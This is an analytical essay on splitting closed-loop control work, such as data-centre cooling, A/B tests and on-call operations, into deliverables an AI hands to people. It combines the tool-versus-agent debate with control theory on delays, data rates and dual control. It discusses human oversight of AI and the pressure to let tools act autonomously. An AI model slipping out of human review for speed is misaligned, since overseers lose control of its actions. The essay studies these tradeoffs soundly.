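# Closed-loop tasks: can work that depends on acting, observing and adapting be split into one-shot deliverables?

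## What closed-loop work is and how it might be split

In closed-loop work, each action depends on measurements of what earlier actions did. Cooling a data centre, a building full of computer servers, is an example. Chillers, pumps and fans carry away the heat the servers give off. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes a system that runs such equipment for Google. Every five minutes, software takes readings from thousands of sensors. Neural networks predict how different combinations of actions would change energy use and temperature, and the software picks the combination that should use the least energy while staying within safety limits. A control system on the site checks those actions against its own limits and carries them out. Five minutes later, the software takes new readings and chooses again.

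Running a chemical plant, testing changes to a website and keeping an online service up all depend on acting, observing the result and adapting. Some people hope to confine AI to deliverables, which are finished outputs, such as a plan, a recommendation or a program, that someone can judge before using them. Closed-loop work is hard to fit to this approach. Running a cooling plant, for example, has no single finished output, because the right pump speed at noon depends partly on the effect of the speed at 11:55. Anyone who wants only deliverables therefore has to split the job into pieces, and the question is how much of its value would remain.

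### The parts of a loop

Control engineers call the system under control the plant, whether it is a reactor, a building, a patient or a computer service. The controller turns measurements into actions, and can be a formula, a program, an AI model or a person. A setpoint is a target value, such as a water temperature, that a lower-level controller then maintains. A disturbance is an outside change that affects the plant, such as a hot afternoon, a jump in computing load or a failed pump.

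A closed loop keeps changing its actions in response to fresh measurements, while an open loop follows actions fixed in advance, whatever happens afterwards. FBSwiki's *Introduction*, part of the online companion to a control textbook, defines a loop as closed when the controller and the plant (the system being controlled) influence each other in a cycle, and as open when that cycle is broken. Splitting a job means either breaking the cycle somewhere or routing it through a person. The update interval is the time between one use of fresh measurements and the next, which is five minutes in Google's case.

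A worked example in the textbook chapter *An Overview and Brief History of Feedback Control* shows what the cycle buys. A car is travelling at about 65 mph. Each extra degree of throttle adds 10 mph, and each 1% of uphill slope takes away 5. With throttle angle u and slope w, the speed is

y = 10u − 5w.

An open-loop cruise control ignores the speedometer and sets u = r/10, where r is the desired speed. The result is y = r − 5w, which is perfect on the flat and 5 mph too slow on a 1% slope. A closed-loop version sets the throttle in proportion to the shortfall, u = 10(r − y). Substituting that into the first equation gives

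y = (100r − 5w)/101.

The same slope now slows the car by only about 0.05 mph, a drop 101 times smaller than before. The car settles at 64.4 mph on the flat instead of 65, but the designer can correct this by setting the target one per cent higher.

Feedback also compensates for mistaken assumptions about the car. Suppose the engine is a tenth weaker than the designer believed, so that a degree of throttle adds only 9 mph. On a level road the open-loop car drops to 58.5 mph, while the closed-loop car slows by less than a tenth of a mile per hour. The closed-loop design needs neither a forecast of the hill nor an accurate measurement of the engine. A plan written in advance can allow only for what its author foresees. The chapter's example is a power station, where the daily cycle of electricity demand is well known and operators can signal the boiler controller before demand rises. But feedback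 can make a system unstable if the correction is too strong, as when a microphone picks up sound from its own loudspeaker and causes a squeal.

The other jobs fit the same description, at very different speeds. In a chemical plant, a disturbance might be a change in the feedstock. The basic loops that hold a temperature or a flow typically take a new reading every second or so, while the layer that chooses their setpoints may run every few minutes or hours. In A/B testing, a company shows two versions of a product to randomly chosen users and compares what they do. Here the users are the plant, holidays and news events are disturbances, and a round commonly lasts a week or two. An on-call engineer, the person whose phone rings when an online service breaks, works at no fixed interval. An alarm starts the loop, then the engineer changes something, watches the graphs for a few minutes and changes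 something else. These timings are typical orders of magnitude, and individual sites vary a lot.

### The dispute over tools and agents

In a critique of the Singularity Institute, a group working on the risks of advanced AI, Karnofsky (2012), then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued for AI that recommends actions but doesn't carry them out. Karnofsky defined an agent as a system that calculates which action would maximise some parameter, given the existing data, and then executes it. A tool makes the same calculation but displays the best action, its likely effects and the alternatives in a form that a person can use. Google Maps, for example, scores routes and shows the best one, and a driver who dislikes it can change the settings or ignore it. Nearly all modern software calculates and executes in separate steps, so the programmer can leave out the execution.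 Karnofsky thought a tool should be the default picture even of an AI far more capable than people.

The words "existing data" matter most for closed-loop work. Karnofsky answered the objection that a tool might need to gather information by saying that it takes its data as fixed. If more data would help, the tool can explain what to collect and why, and people can drop particular review steps once experience shows that the proposals are sound. Treating data as fixed does little harm with a map, because the roads don't change while the driver reads the screen. With a cooling plant, every action puts the data out of date, so somebody has to consult the tool again a few minutes later. Karnofsky also remarks in the same post that complex plans usually fail "when unaccompanied by feedback loops". That was a warning against switching on an all-powerful AI on the strength of a theory, but it applies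 equally to a long plan that a tool prints out for people to follow.

The best-known reply is *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, by the pseudonymous essayist Gwern. Gwern argues that systems learn more from experiments they choose themselves. The economic argument is that people slow the loop down and that buyers want outcomes.

The claim about speed rests on Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that gives the maximum speedup of a process when only some of its steps get faster. If a person takes up a fraction h of the time in each cycle, even infinitely fast software can make the cycle run at most 1/h times as fast. Gwern's example is high-frequency trading. If human oversight accounts for half the delay in each decision, the system can never run more than twice as fast as it does now, a limit no firm in that business could tolerate. People can also add errors. In "advanced chess", where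 a human and a chess program play as a team, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to check for blunders. Later the program did most of the playing, and the humans still helped a great deal by choosing among its suggestions. By around 2007, according to Gwern, games were increasingly decided by human mistakes, some as trivial as a misclick.

How much this matters depends on the plant. An analyst who spends an hour approving the next round of a two-week A/B test adds about 0.3% to the cycle, so removing the analyst would barely speed it up. The argument is strong for trading but weak for website tests, and most of the interesting cases lie between the two.

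Gwern argues that people want to reach their destination, and that good directions are only a substitute. Gwern allows that regulation, unusual situations and fear of rare disasters may slow the move to agents, but expects the pressure to persist. A system administrator's comment on Karnofsky's post *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* gives this some support from working practice. The usual way to automate a task, the commenter wrote, is to write something that answers the question and, once it answers reliably, let it act with as little human input as possible. The commenter added that they had learned to do this safely only through long experience and many errors. In *Can we evaluate the “tool versus agent” AGI prediction?* (2023), a forum thread looking back after eleven years, one participant credited Karnofsky with partly foreseeing the boom in generative AI but thought Gwern's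 prediction was winning, since developers were turning those models into agents as fast as they could. If Anyone Builds It's *Aren’t AIs just tools?* also attributes the trend to business sense and to what users want.

All of this is much stronger evidence about the direction of the pressure than about how much value a split loses. A firm might automate the last step to save an operator's wages even if written advice was already delivering nearly all the energy savings.

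Drexler, an engineer then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, takes a position in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that is easy to mistake for Karnofsky's. He expects advanced AI to arrive as a collection of services, each built to deliver "bounded results with bounded resources in bounded times". The discussion forum LessWrong contrasts such a service with an AI that pursues open-ended goals over an unlimited period. A bounded service can still act. In a 2018 talk, also titled *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler counted self-driving cars among the services and called them agents with bounded tasks. A car journey ends at a known place, but along the way the software senses the road and adjusts the steering many times a second.

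Drexler also concedes that competition will favour direct AI control in fast "tactical" tasks such as missile guidance and financial trading. But he argues that people can keep the strategic decisions, where quality matters more than speed. He reasons that a system able to make an excellent decision could also offer people a set of excellent options. In a cooling plant, the AI would probably set the pump speeds and the operators would set the permitted temperature range. Many jobs have no such obvious division between tactical and strategic decisions.

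### Aims about outputs and aims about the world

Karnofsky and Drexler both care about what an AI system aims at, as well as who triggers its actions. A system can meet an output-directed objective just by producing a good output. Drexler's standard example is translation, where the system takes in text, produces text and stops, and a better translation is just a better piece of text. A world-directed objective is met only when the world is in a particular state. One example is keeping servers cool on a small energy bill. Even a well-reasoned schedule of pump speeds fails to meet that objective if the servers overheat.

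Route-finding software can have effects that its objective doesn't cover. A commenter in *Superintelligence 16 Tool AIs*, a LessWrong discussion, described the goal of Google Maps as arranging the pixels on a screen to show the shortest route, with complete indifference to everything else. Gwern points to the countless drivers who follow its directions, which shifts traffic and can make driving in an area worse for everyone. These descriptions are compatible because Google Maps can affect traffic even if its objective concerns only what appears on the screen.

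The objective can also change while the deliverable looks the same. If a company starts training its route software on how soon drivers actually arrived, the driver still sees a line on a map, but the software is now trained to shorten the actual trip. Gwern mentions a similar shift at YouTube, which went from predicting the next video to reinforcement learning, a method that adjusts its choices according to the rewards they bring.

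A world-directed aim can also fail, because the controller tracks it only through a measurement, and the measurement can change without the thing it measures changing. The textbook chapter repeats a story about a new worker at a nitroglycerin factory who was told to keep a temperature reading below 300 degrees. The supervisor found the worker holding the thermometer under a cold tap, which lowered the reading but did not cool the nitroglycerin.

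### Four ways to split a loop

There are four main ways to split a closed-loop job into deliverables. They differ in who observes the plant during the work and who acts on it.

| Split | What the AI produces | Who observes | Who acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed plan | One list of all the actions | Nobody whose observations can change the plan | Staff or a timer |
| Repeated advice | A recommendation at each interval | The AI and a human operator | The operator |
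| Handed-over controller | A formula or program, designed once | Sensors that feed the finished controller | The finished controller |
| Batched experiment | The design for one round of trials | Staff or software during the round, the AI afterwards | Whoever runs the trials |

Under a fixed plan, the AI might use tomorrow's weather forecast and the expected computing load to write out every pump speed for the day. This is attractive because an engineer can inspect the whole list before anything moves. But the plan is an open loop, so like the cruise control that doesn't use its speedometer, it can't correct for what actually happens. It should work well where disturbances are predictable, as with the boiler and the daily demand for power, and badly where they are not.

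With repeated advice, the AI recommends each action and a person carries it out, so the loop stays closed. Google's cooling software worked this way before it took direct control. The AI sees fresh readings, so it can correct for a hot afternoon if the operator keeps up. At one recommendation every five minutes, the operator gets 288 a day. In practice an operator will either act less often or stop reading them carefully, and someone who approves everything unread provides little oversight.

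When the AI hands over a controller, it never touches the running plant. It designs a rule, people test the rule, and simple machinery applies it at whatever speed the plant requires. The cruise-control formula u = 10(r − y) is one such rule. An engineer can check this single line in advance, and it then corrects for hills without any information about them. Drexler argues generally that keeping the development of a system separate from its use yields stable products that people can test extensively before release. The arrangement is weak when the plant changes in ways the designer did not allow for, such as when a heat exchanger fouls or a new hall of servers is added. Somebody then has to notice and order a new design, which creates a second, slower loop around the fast one. Drexler describes this for self-driving cars, where a central development system learns from the combined experience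 of the whole fleet and sends out upgrades.

A batched experiment suits jobs whose aim is to find something out. For example, the AI might propose ten chiller settings to try over two weeks. Staff try them all, and the AI studies the results only when the round is over. It cannot abandon a setting that looks hopeless on the second day, so some of the two weeks is wasted. The amount of waste depends on the number of rounds.

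Real jobs often combine several of these. An AI might recommend a new water temperature every hour, an operator might approve it, and a conventional controller might hold it second by second. Such a plant has two update intervals, and an hour's delay in the longer one may do no harm because the other is so short. This is one reason why whether a human is in the loop is a poor guide to how much harm a split does.

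### Share of value kept

A simple ratio allows comparison across such different jobs. The share of value kept is the gain of the split version over the old practice, divided by the gain of the uninterrupted AI loop over the same practice:

share = (V_split − V_old) / (V_loop − V_old),

where V is the value each way of working produces, after costs.

Suppose a data centre spends $1,000 a day on power for cooling. An uninterrupted AI loop would cut that to $800, and hourly advice to an operator would cut it to $850. The advice therefore keeps $150 of the $200 saving, or 75%. If the operator's extra attention costs $40 a day, the share drops to 55%, so a study's result depends on whether it counts labour. If the AI instead writes a fixed plan each morning, cooling power costs $900 on an ordinary day, a share of 50%. On a day when the forecast is wrong, it costs $1,060, which is more than the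 original $1,000 and gives a share of −30%. If the forecast is wrong one day in five and the other figures stay the same, the average share is 34%. The share can also exceed 100% if the operator catches mistakes that the uninterrupted loop would have made.

The ratio needs a common baseline, which published results often lack. Gamble and Gao compare direct AI control with the plants' performance before AI control. If another team had measured an advisory system in a different building, with a different year's weather and older equipment, dividing one saving by the other would be meaningless. Some work also has no old practice to compare with. And where the uninterrupted loop barely improves on the old practice, the denominator is close to zero, so small measurement errors can change the ratio greatly.

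Very large losses cause a different problem, because the share can depend almost entirely on a guess about how often they happen. Suppose that hourly advice, by reacting late, lets the invented data centre overheat once in 10,000 days, at a cost of $10 million. That loss averages $1,000 a day and lowers the share from 75% to −425%. A trial lasting a few months could not show whether the true rate is once in 10,000 days or once in 100,000. Even a good estimate would not help for plants whose errors keep growing without feedback, because the loss from a fixed plan then depends mainly on how long anyone lets it run. One example is the Segway, a two-wheeled standing scooter that falls over as soon as its controller stops.

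## What control theory says about acting on old information

A simple model shows how much a plant loses when its controller acts on old readings, and why the loss differs so much from one plant to another. One number, x, describes how far the plant is from its target, such as how many degrees too warm a room is. At each step

x_next = a·x + u + w,

where u is the action and w is a random disturbance that averages zero and doesn't depend on earlier disturbances. The aim is to hold x at zero, and acting costs nothing. The score is the average of x², which is the variance of x, in units of the disturbance's own variance. Lower is better.

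The number a describes how the plant behaves without control input. With a = 0.9, a deviation shrinks by 10% at each step. With a = 0.99, it shrinks by only 1%, so the plant is sluggish. With a = 1.1, it grows by 10% and the plant is unstable.

### The price of a longer update interval

If the controller measures x at every step, the best action is u = −a·x. This cancels everything left over from the past, so x is just the newest disturbance and its variance is 1. No controller can do better, because none can cancel a disturbance before it arrives.

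Without feedback, the effects of old disturbances accumulate. The latest disturbance contributes 1 to the variance, the one before it a², the one before that a⁴, and so on. If a is below 1, the total is 1/(1 − a²), which is 5.3 for a = 0.9 and 50.3 for a = 0.99. Because the disturbances average zero, the best plan written in advance sets every action to zero, so no fixed plan can reduce this variance.

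Now suppose the controller gets a fresh measurement only every n steps. It cancels the deviation it has just measured, so one step later x contains a single disturbance. The controller has no news of that disturbance. Its best guess is that x is zero, and it does nothing until the next reading. After j steps the variance has grown to

V_j = 1 + a² + … + a^(2(j−1)) = (1 − a^(2j))/(1 − a²),

and the average over the whole cycle is

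V(n) = (1/n) × the sum over j = 1 to n of (1 − a^(2j))/(1 − a²).

Nishida and Okano (2026), in *Linear Quadratic Control With Event-Based Control Actions*, derive a more general formula for plants with many states, noisy sensors and penalized actions, where the controller acts only at every p-th step. With one exactly measured state and no penalty on actions, it reduces to the formula above. The table gives the values of this simpler formula and, in brackets, the share of value kept if "no feedback" is taken as the old practice.

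| Steps between measurements | a = 0.9 | a = 0.99 | a = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 (100%) | 1.0 (100%) | 1.0 |
| 5 | 2.3 (69%) | 2.9 (96%) | 4.0 |
| 10 | 3.3 (46%) | 5.2 (92%) | 11 |
| 20 | 4.2 (26%) | 9.3 (83%) | 56 |
| 50 | 4.8 (11%) | 18.9 (64%) | about 7,600 |
| Never | 5.3 (0%) | 50.3 (0%) | grows without limit |

So the same ten-step interval keeps 46% of the benefit of feedback in one plant and 92% in another. For a below 1 the share simplifies to

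share = (1/n) × (1 + a² + a⁴ + … + a^(2(n−1))),

and each term is the fraction of a fresh reading's usefulness that remains as the reading ages. With a = 0.9 a deviation halves in about seven steps, so after ten steps an old reading says little about the present. With a = 0.99 the halving takes 69 steps, and a ten-step-old reading is still nearly current.

The high percentage for the sluggish plant makes control look a little better than it is. The plant's variance at ten steps is 5.2, compared with 3.3 for the faster plant. The percentage is high only because the sluggish plant's variance is so large without control. If the requirement is an absolute limit, such as a temperature above which servers fail, only the variance matters.

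For a = 1.1, the share doesn't distinguish between intervals. The variance without feedback grows without limit (it is already about 900 million after 100 steps), so every interval in the table would score 100% against that baseline. A better baseline would be the plant's current controller, since nobody runs an unstable plant without one. The variances are still informative. Going from ten steps to fifty multiplies the loss by about 700, whereas the loss for the plant with a = 0.9 rises by less than 50%.

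The plant's speed and stability therefore determine how long a controller can go between updates. Hourly readings might be enough for a thick-walled building but would be far too infrequent for a reactor that can run away in minutes. If we know only that "the AI advises only once an hour", we can infer almost nothing about how much value is lost without also knowing how fast the plant changes.

### Late, missed and well-timed readings

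Delay in receiving readings is worse than a long interval between them. Suppose the controller receives a reading at every step, but each arrives d steps late. It can still estimate the plant's current state if it has a record of the actions applied since the reading was taken. But it can't detect the disturbances of the last d steps, so the variance is always V_(d+1). The share of value kept is a^(2d).

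With a = 0.9 and a nine-step delay, that comes to 15%, against 46% for prompt readings every ten steps. The delay does more harm because every action relies on information nine steps old, whereas with prompt readings only the last action in each cycle does. For the unstable plant, the variance is 27 with the delay and 11 with prompt readings. So if an operator takes nine steps to approve each recommendation, sending recommendations more often won't help much.

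People also miss things. Suppose each reading has probability p of going unused, independently of the others. The variance then settles at

V = 1/(1 − p·a²),

as long as p·a² is below 1. If nine readings in ten go unused, the plant with a = 0.9 has a variance of 3.7, not much worse than the 3.3 it gets from a reading at exactly every tenth step. But with a = 1.1, p·a² is 1.09 and the average of x² grows without limit. A punctual operator who looks at every tenth reading holds the plant at 11, and an erratic one who looks equally often loses it. The damage comes from rare long gaps, during which the deviation grows faster than the gap becomes unlikely.

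The threshold p < 1/a² is a known result about unreliable communication links. *Data Rate Theorem for Stabilization Over Time-Varying Feedback Channels* (Minero, Franceschetti and colleagues, 2009) proves a broader condition for links whose capacity varies at random, which reduces to this threshold when the link delivers either a full reading or nothing. The tolerable loss is 83% for a = 1.1 and 25% for a = 2.

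Choosing when to take each reading can give better control than taking readings at regular intervals. Åström and Bernhardsson (2002), in *Comparison of Riemann and Lebesque sampling for first order stochastic systems*, showed this for some simple plants by sampling only when a measurement crossed a limit. Thelander Andrén, Bernhardsson and colleagues (2017), in *On Event-Based Sampling for LQG-Optimal Control*, compared the two approaches at the same average sampling rate, for a plant that neither drifts back nor runs away (the continuous-time counterpart of a = 1). Sampling at the best times cut the performance loss due to sampling to a third of the loss under regular sampling. The advantage shrinks as plants get more complicated. With ten equally important states of this kind, the loss under regular sampling is only 1.2 times as large as with the best-timed samples.

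An on-call engineer works roughly this way, responding to an alarm instead of following a schedule. This reduces attention and communication but not observation, because something still has to watch the plant continuously to detect when x crosses the limit. Splitting work this way requires a cheap, reliable monitor next to the plant, and how well the split works depends on whether the alarm covers the things that go wrong.

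### How much information feedback needs

Control theorists have also asked how detailed the readings must be. The data-rate theorem gives the answer in bits, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. A controller can keep a linear plant from running away only if the average number of bits it receives per step, R, satisfies

R > the sum of log₂|λ_i| over all eigenvalues with |λ_i| > 1.

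The eigenvalues λ_i are the factors by which the plant's separate patterns of deviation grow or shrink in one step when nobody acts. The one-number model has a single eigenvalue, a. Patterns that shrink by themselves stay bounded without any information, so they are not included in the sum.

The minimum exists because the controller's uncertainty grows at each step and only messages can reduce it. Suppose the controller knows only that x lies somewhere in an interval of width L. One step later the interval has stretched to a·L, plus some room for the new disturbance. Actions can shift the interval but can't narrow it. A message of R bits distinguishes 2^R possibilities, so at best it cuts the width by a factor of 2^R. Each step therefore multiplies the uncertainty by at least a/2^R, and the uncertainty stays bounded only if 2^R exceeds a. Gupta and Murray's *Lecture Summary* explains that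 the same argument works for plants with many states, with volumes in place of widths. It adds that some scheme can stabilise the plant at any rate above the minimum.

For a = 1.1 the minimum is about 0.14 bits per step. If the disturbances have a known maximum size, one yes-or-no answer every seven steps is enough, because the interval of possible states stretches by a factor of 1.1⁷, or about 1.95, and each answer halves it. One answer every eight steps is not enough, since 1.1⁸ is about 2.14. Over ten steps the interval stretches by a factor of about 2.6, so an operator who reported only "too low", "about right" or "too high" every ten steps would supply enough information, because three possible answers can cut the interval to a third.

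Researchers proved the theorem first for one state and bounded disturbances, then for many states, and then for disturbances of unlimited size (Kostina and Hassibi, 2016, *Rate-cost tradeoffs in control*). Nair, Evans and colleagues (2004), in *Topological Feedback Entropy and Nonlinear Stabilization*, found the same sum of logarithms for a nonlinear plant near a resting point. They define the minimum without reference to any coding scheme or controller, so it is a property of the plant.

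Staying bounded is a weak requirement, however. If disturbances range between −1 and 1, then by the inequality Gupta and Murray give, no scheme can guarantee to keep |x| below 1/(1 − a/2^R). For a = 1.1 that limit is 24 at 0.2 bits per step and 2.2 at one bit per step. Kostina and Hassibi treat the average instead of the worst case. In the one-number model with Gaussian (bell-curve) disturbances, their result implies that holding the variance at b takes at least

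R = log₂ a + ½·log₂(1 + 1/(b − 1))

bits per step. With a = 1.1, a variance of 11 needs at least 0.21 bits, a variance of 2 needs 0.64, and a variance of 1.1 needs 1.9. These are floors. *Rate-Cost Tradeoffs in Nonlinear Control* (2026) notes that nobody has shown that a real coding scheme can reach the floor exactly.

The theorem captures almost none of the effect of delay. Gupta and Murray's version allows for a constant delay, but the minimum rate doesn't depend on how long it is. In the one-number model with a = 1.1, a delay of fifty steps gives a variance of about 79,000 even with perfect readings. The plant still counts as stable, though swings that large could be dangerous.

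The standard theorem also assumes that a is known exactly. Okano and Ishii (2018), in *Minimum data rate for stabilization of linear systems with parametric uncertainties*, study controllers that are given only a range for a and don't narrow it during operation. If a lies between 1.65 and 2.35, their formula requires 1.28 bits per step, compared with 1.23 if a is known to be 2.35, the worst value in the range. If the range extends a full unit on either side of its midpoint, no fixed data rate suffices for this class of controllers.

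Delays, missed readings and poor knowledge of the plant do far more damage than a limit on the number of bits passed on. That limit probably does little harm for most ways of splitting a job, because a person can easily pass on a few bits an hour and a mildly unstable plant needs very few.

### Handing over the rule

In the one-number model, the entire benefit of feedback comes from the rule u = −a·x. An AI could write down that rule and deliver it once. A cheap chip that measures x at every step and applies the rule would then reach a variance of 1, which is 100% of the value. The best fixed plan by the same AI, with the same knowledge of the plant, achieves none of that value because, unlike the rule, it can't use measurements taken after it is delivered.

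Real sensors are noisy, and one might expect the best rule to become entangled with the quality of the sensors. For an important class of plants it doesn't. The separation principle, as Georgiou and Lindquist (2011), in *The Separation Principle in Stochastic Control, Redux*, set it out, lets a designer solve the control problem and the estimation problem independently. The best action is

u = K·x̂,

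where x̂ is the current estimate of the state. The gain K depends on the plant and on the costs of deviation and action, but not on the noise. A Kalman filter, a standard formula that weighs each new reading against a prediction, supplies x̂. Engineers call this certainty equivalence, because the controller treats its estimate as if it were certain. In the one-number model K is still −a, however bad the thermometer.

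It works because a controller that knows its own actions can subtract their effects. In a linear plant those effects add to everything else, so the error in the estimate is the same whether the controller acts strongly or not at all. The textbook *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) splits the cost into a part due to estimation error, which no choice of actions can change, and a remainder that the designer can minimise as though the state were visible.

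The proof is harder than this sketch suggests. Georgiou and Lindquist note that early treatments assumed the estimation error didn't depend on the control rule. That assumption needs proof for nonlinear rules, which might conceivably extract more information from the data. They prove the principle for a wide class of rules and extend it to disturbances that arrive as sudden jumps.

This is the best theoretical support for the handed-over controller. A designer can compute K and the filter's settings in advance, and people can test them and then switch off the AI that found them without any loss. Nishida and Okano's method works this way, computing gains offline and calculating each action from the latest estimate. But the controller still needs measurements while it runs. *Sensor Management in Multi-Stage Stochastic Control Problems with Imperfect State Information* (2025) identifies the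 data available at decision time as the main factor in whether separation holds.

The designer can be fairly wrong about a without losing much performance. Suppose the designer believes a is 0.9 and it is really 1.1. The rule u = −0.9x leaves x_next = 0.2x + w, with a variance of 1.04. That is only 4% above the minimum, even though the designer mistook an unstable plant for a stable one. Errors about the effect of the action can do much more harm. If the action has 2.2 times the expected effect in a plant with a = 0.9, the correction overshoots so far that x_next = −1.08x + w, and a stable plant becomes unstable. If the action works in the opposite direction to the expected one, each step multiplies the deviation by 1.8.

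Separation can also fail when the dynamics are fully known. In the plants that *Learning and Control Beyond Linearity* (2026) analyses, the action changes what the sensor registers. A controller built on separation can then settle on actions that locally maximise the cost function. In one example it never applies any input, so it does no better than a plan fixed in advance.

### Actions that double as experiments

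The effect of an action is hard to learn by watching. An engineer can estimate *a* from how deviations fade while nobody intervenes, but has to push the plant to find out how it responds to pushing. In 1960 the control theorist A. A. Feldbaum concluded that a controller of an uncertain process must both steer it towards the objective and disturb it to learn how it works, as *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference* (2026) summarises his work. Feldbaum called this dual control. In machine learning, the same tension is called the exploration-exploitation tradeoff.

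Klenske and Hennig (2015), in *Dual Control for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, work through it on nearly the same model as above,

x_next = a·x + b·u + w,

where the controller doesn't know b but has a best guess μ, with variance σ². They compare simple rules, which take the following form when acting costs nothing. The certainty-equivalent rule pretends the guess is right and sets u = −a·x/μ. A cautious rule allows for the uncertainty by minimising the expected squared deviation at the next step, which gives

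u = −a·μ·x/(μ² + σ²).

If a = 0.9, μ = 0.5, σ² = 1 and the true b is 1.5, the certainty-equivalent rule multiplies the deviation by −1.8, nearly doubling it and changing its sign. The cautious rule shrinks the deviation to 0.36 of its size.

Caution has its own trap. Acting with strength u reduces the uncertainty about b from σ² to

σ²/(1 + u²σ²),

with the disturbance variance again equal to 1. A controller that hardly acts hardly learns. If σ² is 100 and x is 1, the cautious rule chooses an action of about −0.004, after which the uncertainty is still 99.8. At the next step it will be just as timid. Klenske and Hennig report the established name for this, the "turn-off phenomenon". A deliberate push of size 1 would have cut the uncertainty to about 1, at the price of a large and unpredictable jolt.

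The ideal controller balances the disturbance its action causes now against the better control that action allows later. Even for this tiny model with two steps to go, Klenske and Hennig find no closed formula for the expected cost and estimate it by random sampling. In their example, the best first action is either above or below zero, because taking no action gives the controller no new information. The exact solution can't be computed for most systems, so engineers use approximations. Some approximations deliberately add a test signal. Others look ahead, and the probing results from the calculation itself. *Dual-control based approach to batch process operation under uncertainty* (2019) adapts this second approach to batch processes in chemical plants.

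*Minimax optimal dual control* (Rantzer, 2026) gives an explicit solution for a worst-case version with one input and a known matrix in place of *a*. When the data are insufficient, the controller adds a random component to its action. Once there are enough data, it becomes an ordinary certainty-equivalent controller. In a simulation of an unstable plant with eigenvalues 1.1 and 0.5, the controller did nothing for three steps because exploration wasn't yet worthwhile. It then randomised its action for one step and quickly learned the unknown parameters.

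Rantzer also notes that if the plant is unstable and even the direction of the action's effect is uncertain, no fixed linear rule can stabilise every possible case. An AI that delivers a single gain, computed from its best guess, may therefore deliver one that leaves the plant unstable. It could instead deliver Rantzer's rule, which is itself a formula that people could install and leave to run. But the rule's future actions depend on data it has yet to collect, some of those actions are random by design, and the rule is harder for an engineer to check than u = −0.9x.

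The other option is to run a planned batch of experiments first, then hand over an ordinary controller. In Rantzer's example, a single probing step was nearly enough, but the plant had one input and constant parameters, so the example doesn't show how many rounds of trials harder problems need. If the parameters drift, some experimentation has to continue. *Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls problems with changing parameters "far more challenging" than those where the parameters are unknown but constant.

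### Slow layers above fast ones

Splitting a task does much less harm if the slow part of the work deals with something that changes slowly. In layered control, a slow layer sends setpoints to a fast one. For example, an AI might recommend a water temperature every hour while a conventional controller keeps the water at that temperature.

The one-number model, again with a = 0.9, can show the benefit when the ideal value of x wanders, as the best cooling-water temperature might with the weather. At each step the ideal value moves by a random amount with variance 0.01, a hundredth of the ordinary disturbance's variance. A fast loop measures x at every step and holds it at the setpoint. If the slow layer also updates the setpoint at every step, the average squared distance from the ideal is 1.01. If it updates the setpoint only every ten steps, the setpoint is on average 5.5 steps out of date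 and the average squared distance rises to 1.055, about 4% worse. Slowing the fast loop to every ten steps as well would raise it to 3.3.

A ten-step interval therefore loses very little value in this two-layer design, though it loses more than half in a single-layer one. The fast layer corrects the ordinary disturbances, and the slow layer tracks the ideal setpoint, which barely changes in ten steps. The benefit depends on this difference in speed. If the ideal setpoint changed as fast as the plant, late setpoints would do about as much harm as late actions.

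The slow layer often uses model predictive control. At each update, software uses a model of the plant to calculate a series of future actions or setpoints within limits such as a maximum temperature. It carries out only the beginning of the series, then takes new measurements and calculates again. Google's cooling software follows much the same pattern. Each calculation produces what looks like a fixed plan, but a newer plan replaces most of it before it is carried out. An operator could inspect every plan, but an inspection that took longer than the update interval would add a delay.

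Nishida and Okano's algorithm combines a planner with a faster loop in a similar way. Every h steps, it uses the latest estimate of the state to compare all 2^h patterns of acting and not acting over the next h steps, and adopts the one with the lowest cost. Between those decisions, it recalculates the size of each permitted action from fresh measurements. They prove that the time-averaged total of control cost and a penalty for each action is never higher than with their clock-driven benchmark schedule, and is strictly lower under additional conditions.

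Layering works only while the fast layer can correct the disturbance. A temperature loop can respond to a hot afternoon by opening a valve further. If a pump fails, the loop may open the valve fully and still fall short, and the temperature then drifts until the slow layer next updates. For such disturbances, the slow layer's interval is the update interval of the whole plant, and the single-layer figures apply, including those for a = 1.1 if the plant is unstable. The designer can shorten the wait with an alarm that triggers the slow layer early, or give the fast layer a safe fallback such as shutting down.

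## How many rounds of feedback learning by experiment needs

Some closed-loop work aims to find out which of several options is best. The standard example is the A/B test, in which a company randomly assigns visitors to one of two versions of a web page. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average, so a difference too large to be due to chance must come from the versions.

Mathematicians study the same problem as the multi-armed bandit, a name that comes from slot machines. A learner has K options, called arms, and a total of T trials. Each trial of an arm pays a random reward, and the learner doesn't know the arms' average rewards in advance. Regret is the total reward lost compared with always choosing the best arm:

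regret = T·μ* − (μ of the arm chosen in trial 1 + … + μ of the arm chosen in trial T),

where μ is an arm's average reward and μ* is the highest of these averages. If version A sells to 12% of visitors and version B to 10%, a test that shows B to 25,000 people has a regret of 500 sales. An ordinary A/B test keeps the split between versions fixed until it ends. A bandit algorithm sends more visitors to the better-looking version as results arrive.

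Gwern cites bandits as a case where the freedom to act improves learning, writing that an adaptive bandit will have "much lower regret than any non-adaptive solution". This is true because a non-adaptive solution fixes all its choices before the first result. With two arms and no knowledge of which is better, the safest fixed plan is to try each half the time. If the average rewards differ by 1, that plan loses half a million in reward over a million trials compared with always choosing the better arm, while a good bandit algorithm loses a few dozen. But a batched experiment is adaptive too, because the results of each round shape the next. Gwern's comparison doesn't show how many rounds such an experiment needs to capture most of the gain.

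### A method that learns in rounds

Gao, Han and colleagues (2019), in *Batched Multi-armed Bandits Problem*, analyse a simple method called batched successive elimination:

1. Before the experiment, fix the number of rounds M and the trial numbers t₁, t₂, …, t_M = T at which the rounds end.
2. In every round except the last, try all the surviving arms equally often.
3. At the end of each of these rounds, compute every surviving arm's average reward so far. Drop any arm that trails the leader by at least √(γ·ln(TK)/τ), where τ is the number of times each surviving arm has been tried and γ is a constant that sets the level of caution.
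4. In the last round, use only the arm with the highest average.

The threshold shrinks as trials accumulate because the averages become more reliable. The ln(TK) term raises the threshold above what a single comparison would need, because the method makes many comparisons and should almost never drop the best arm.

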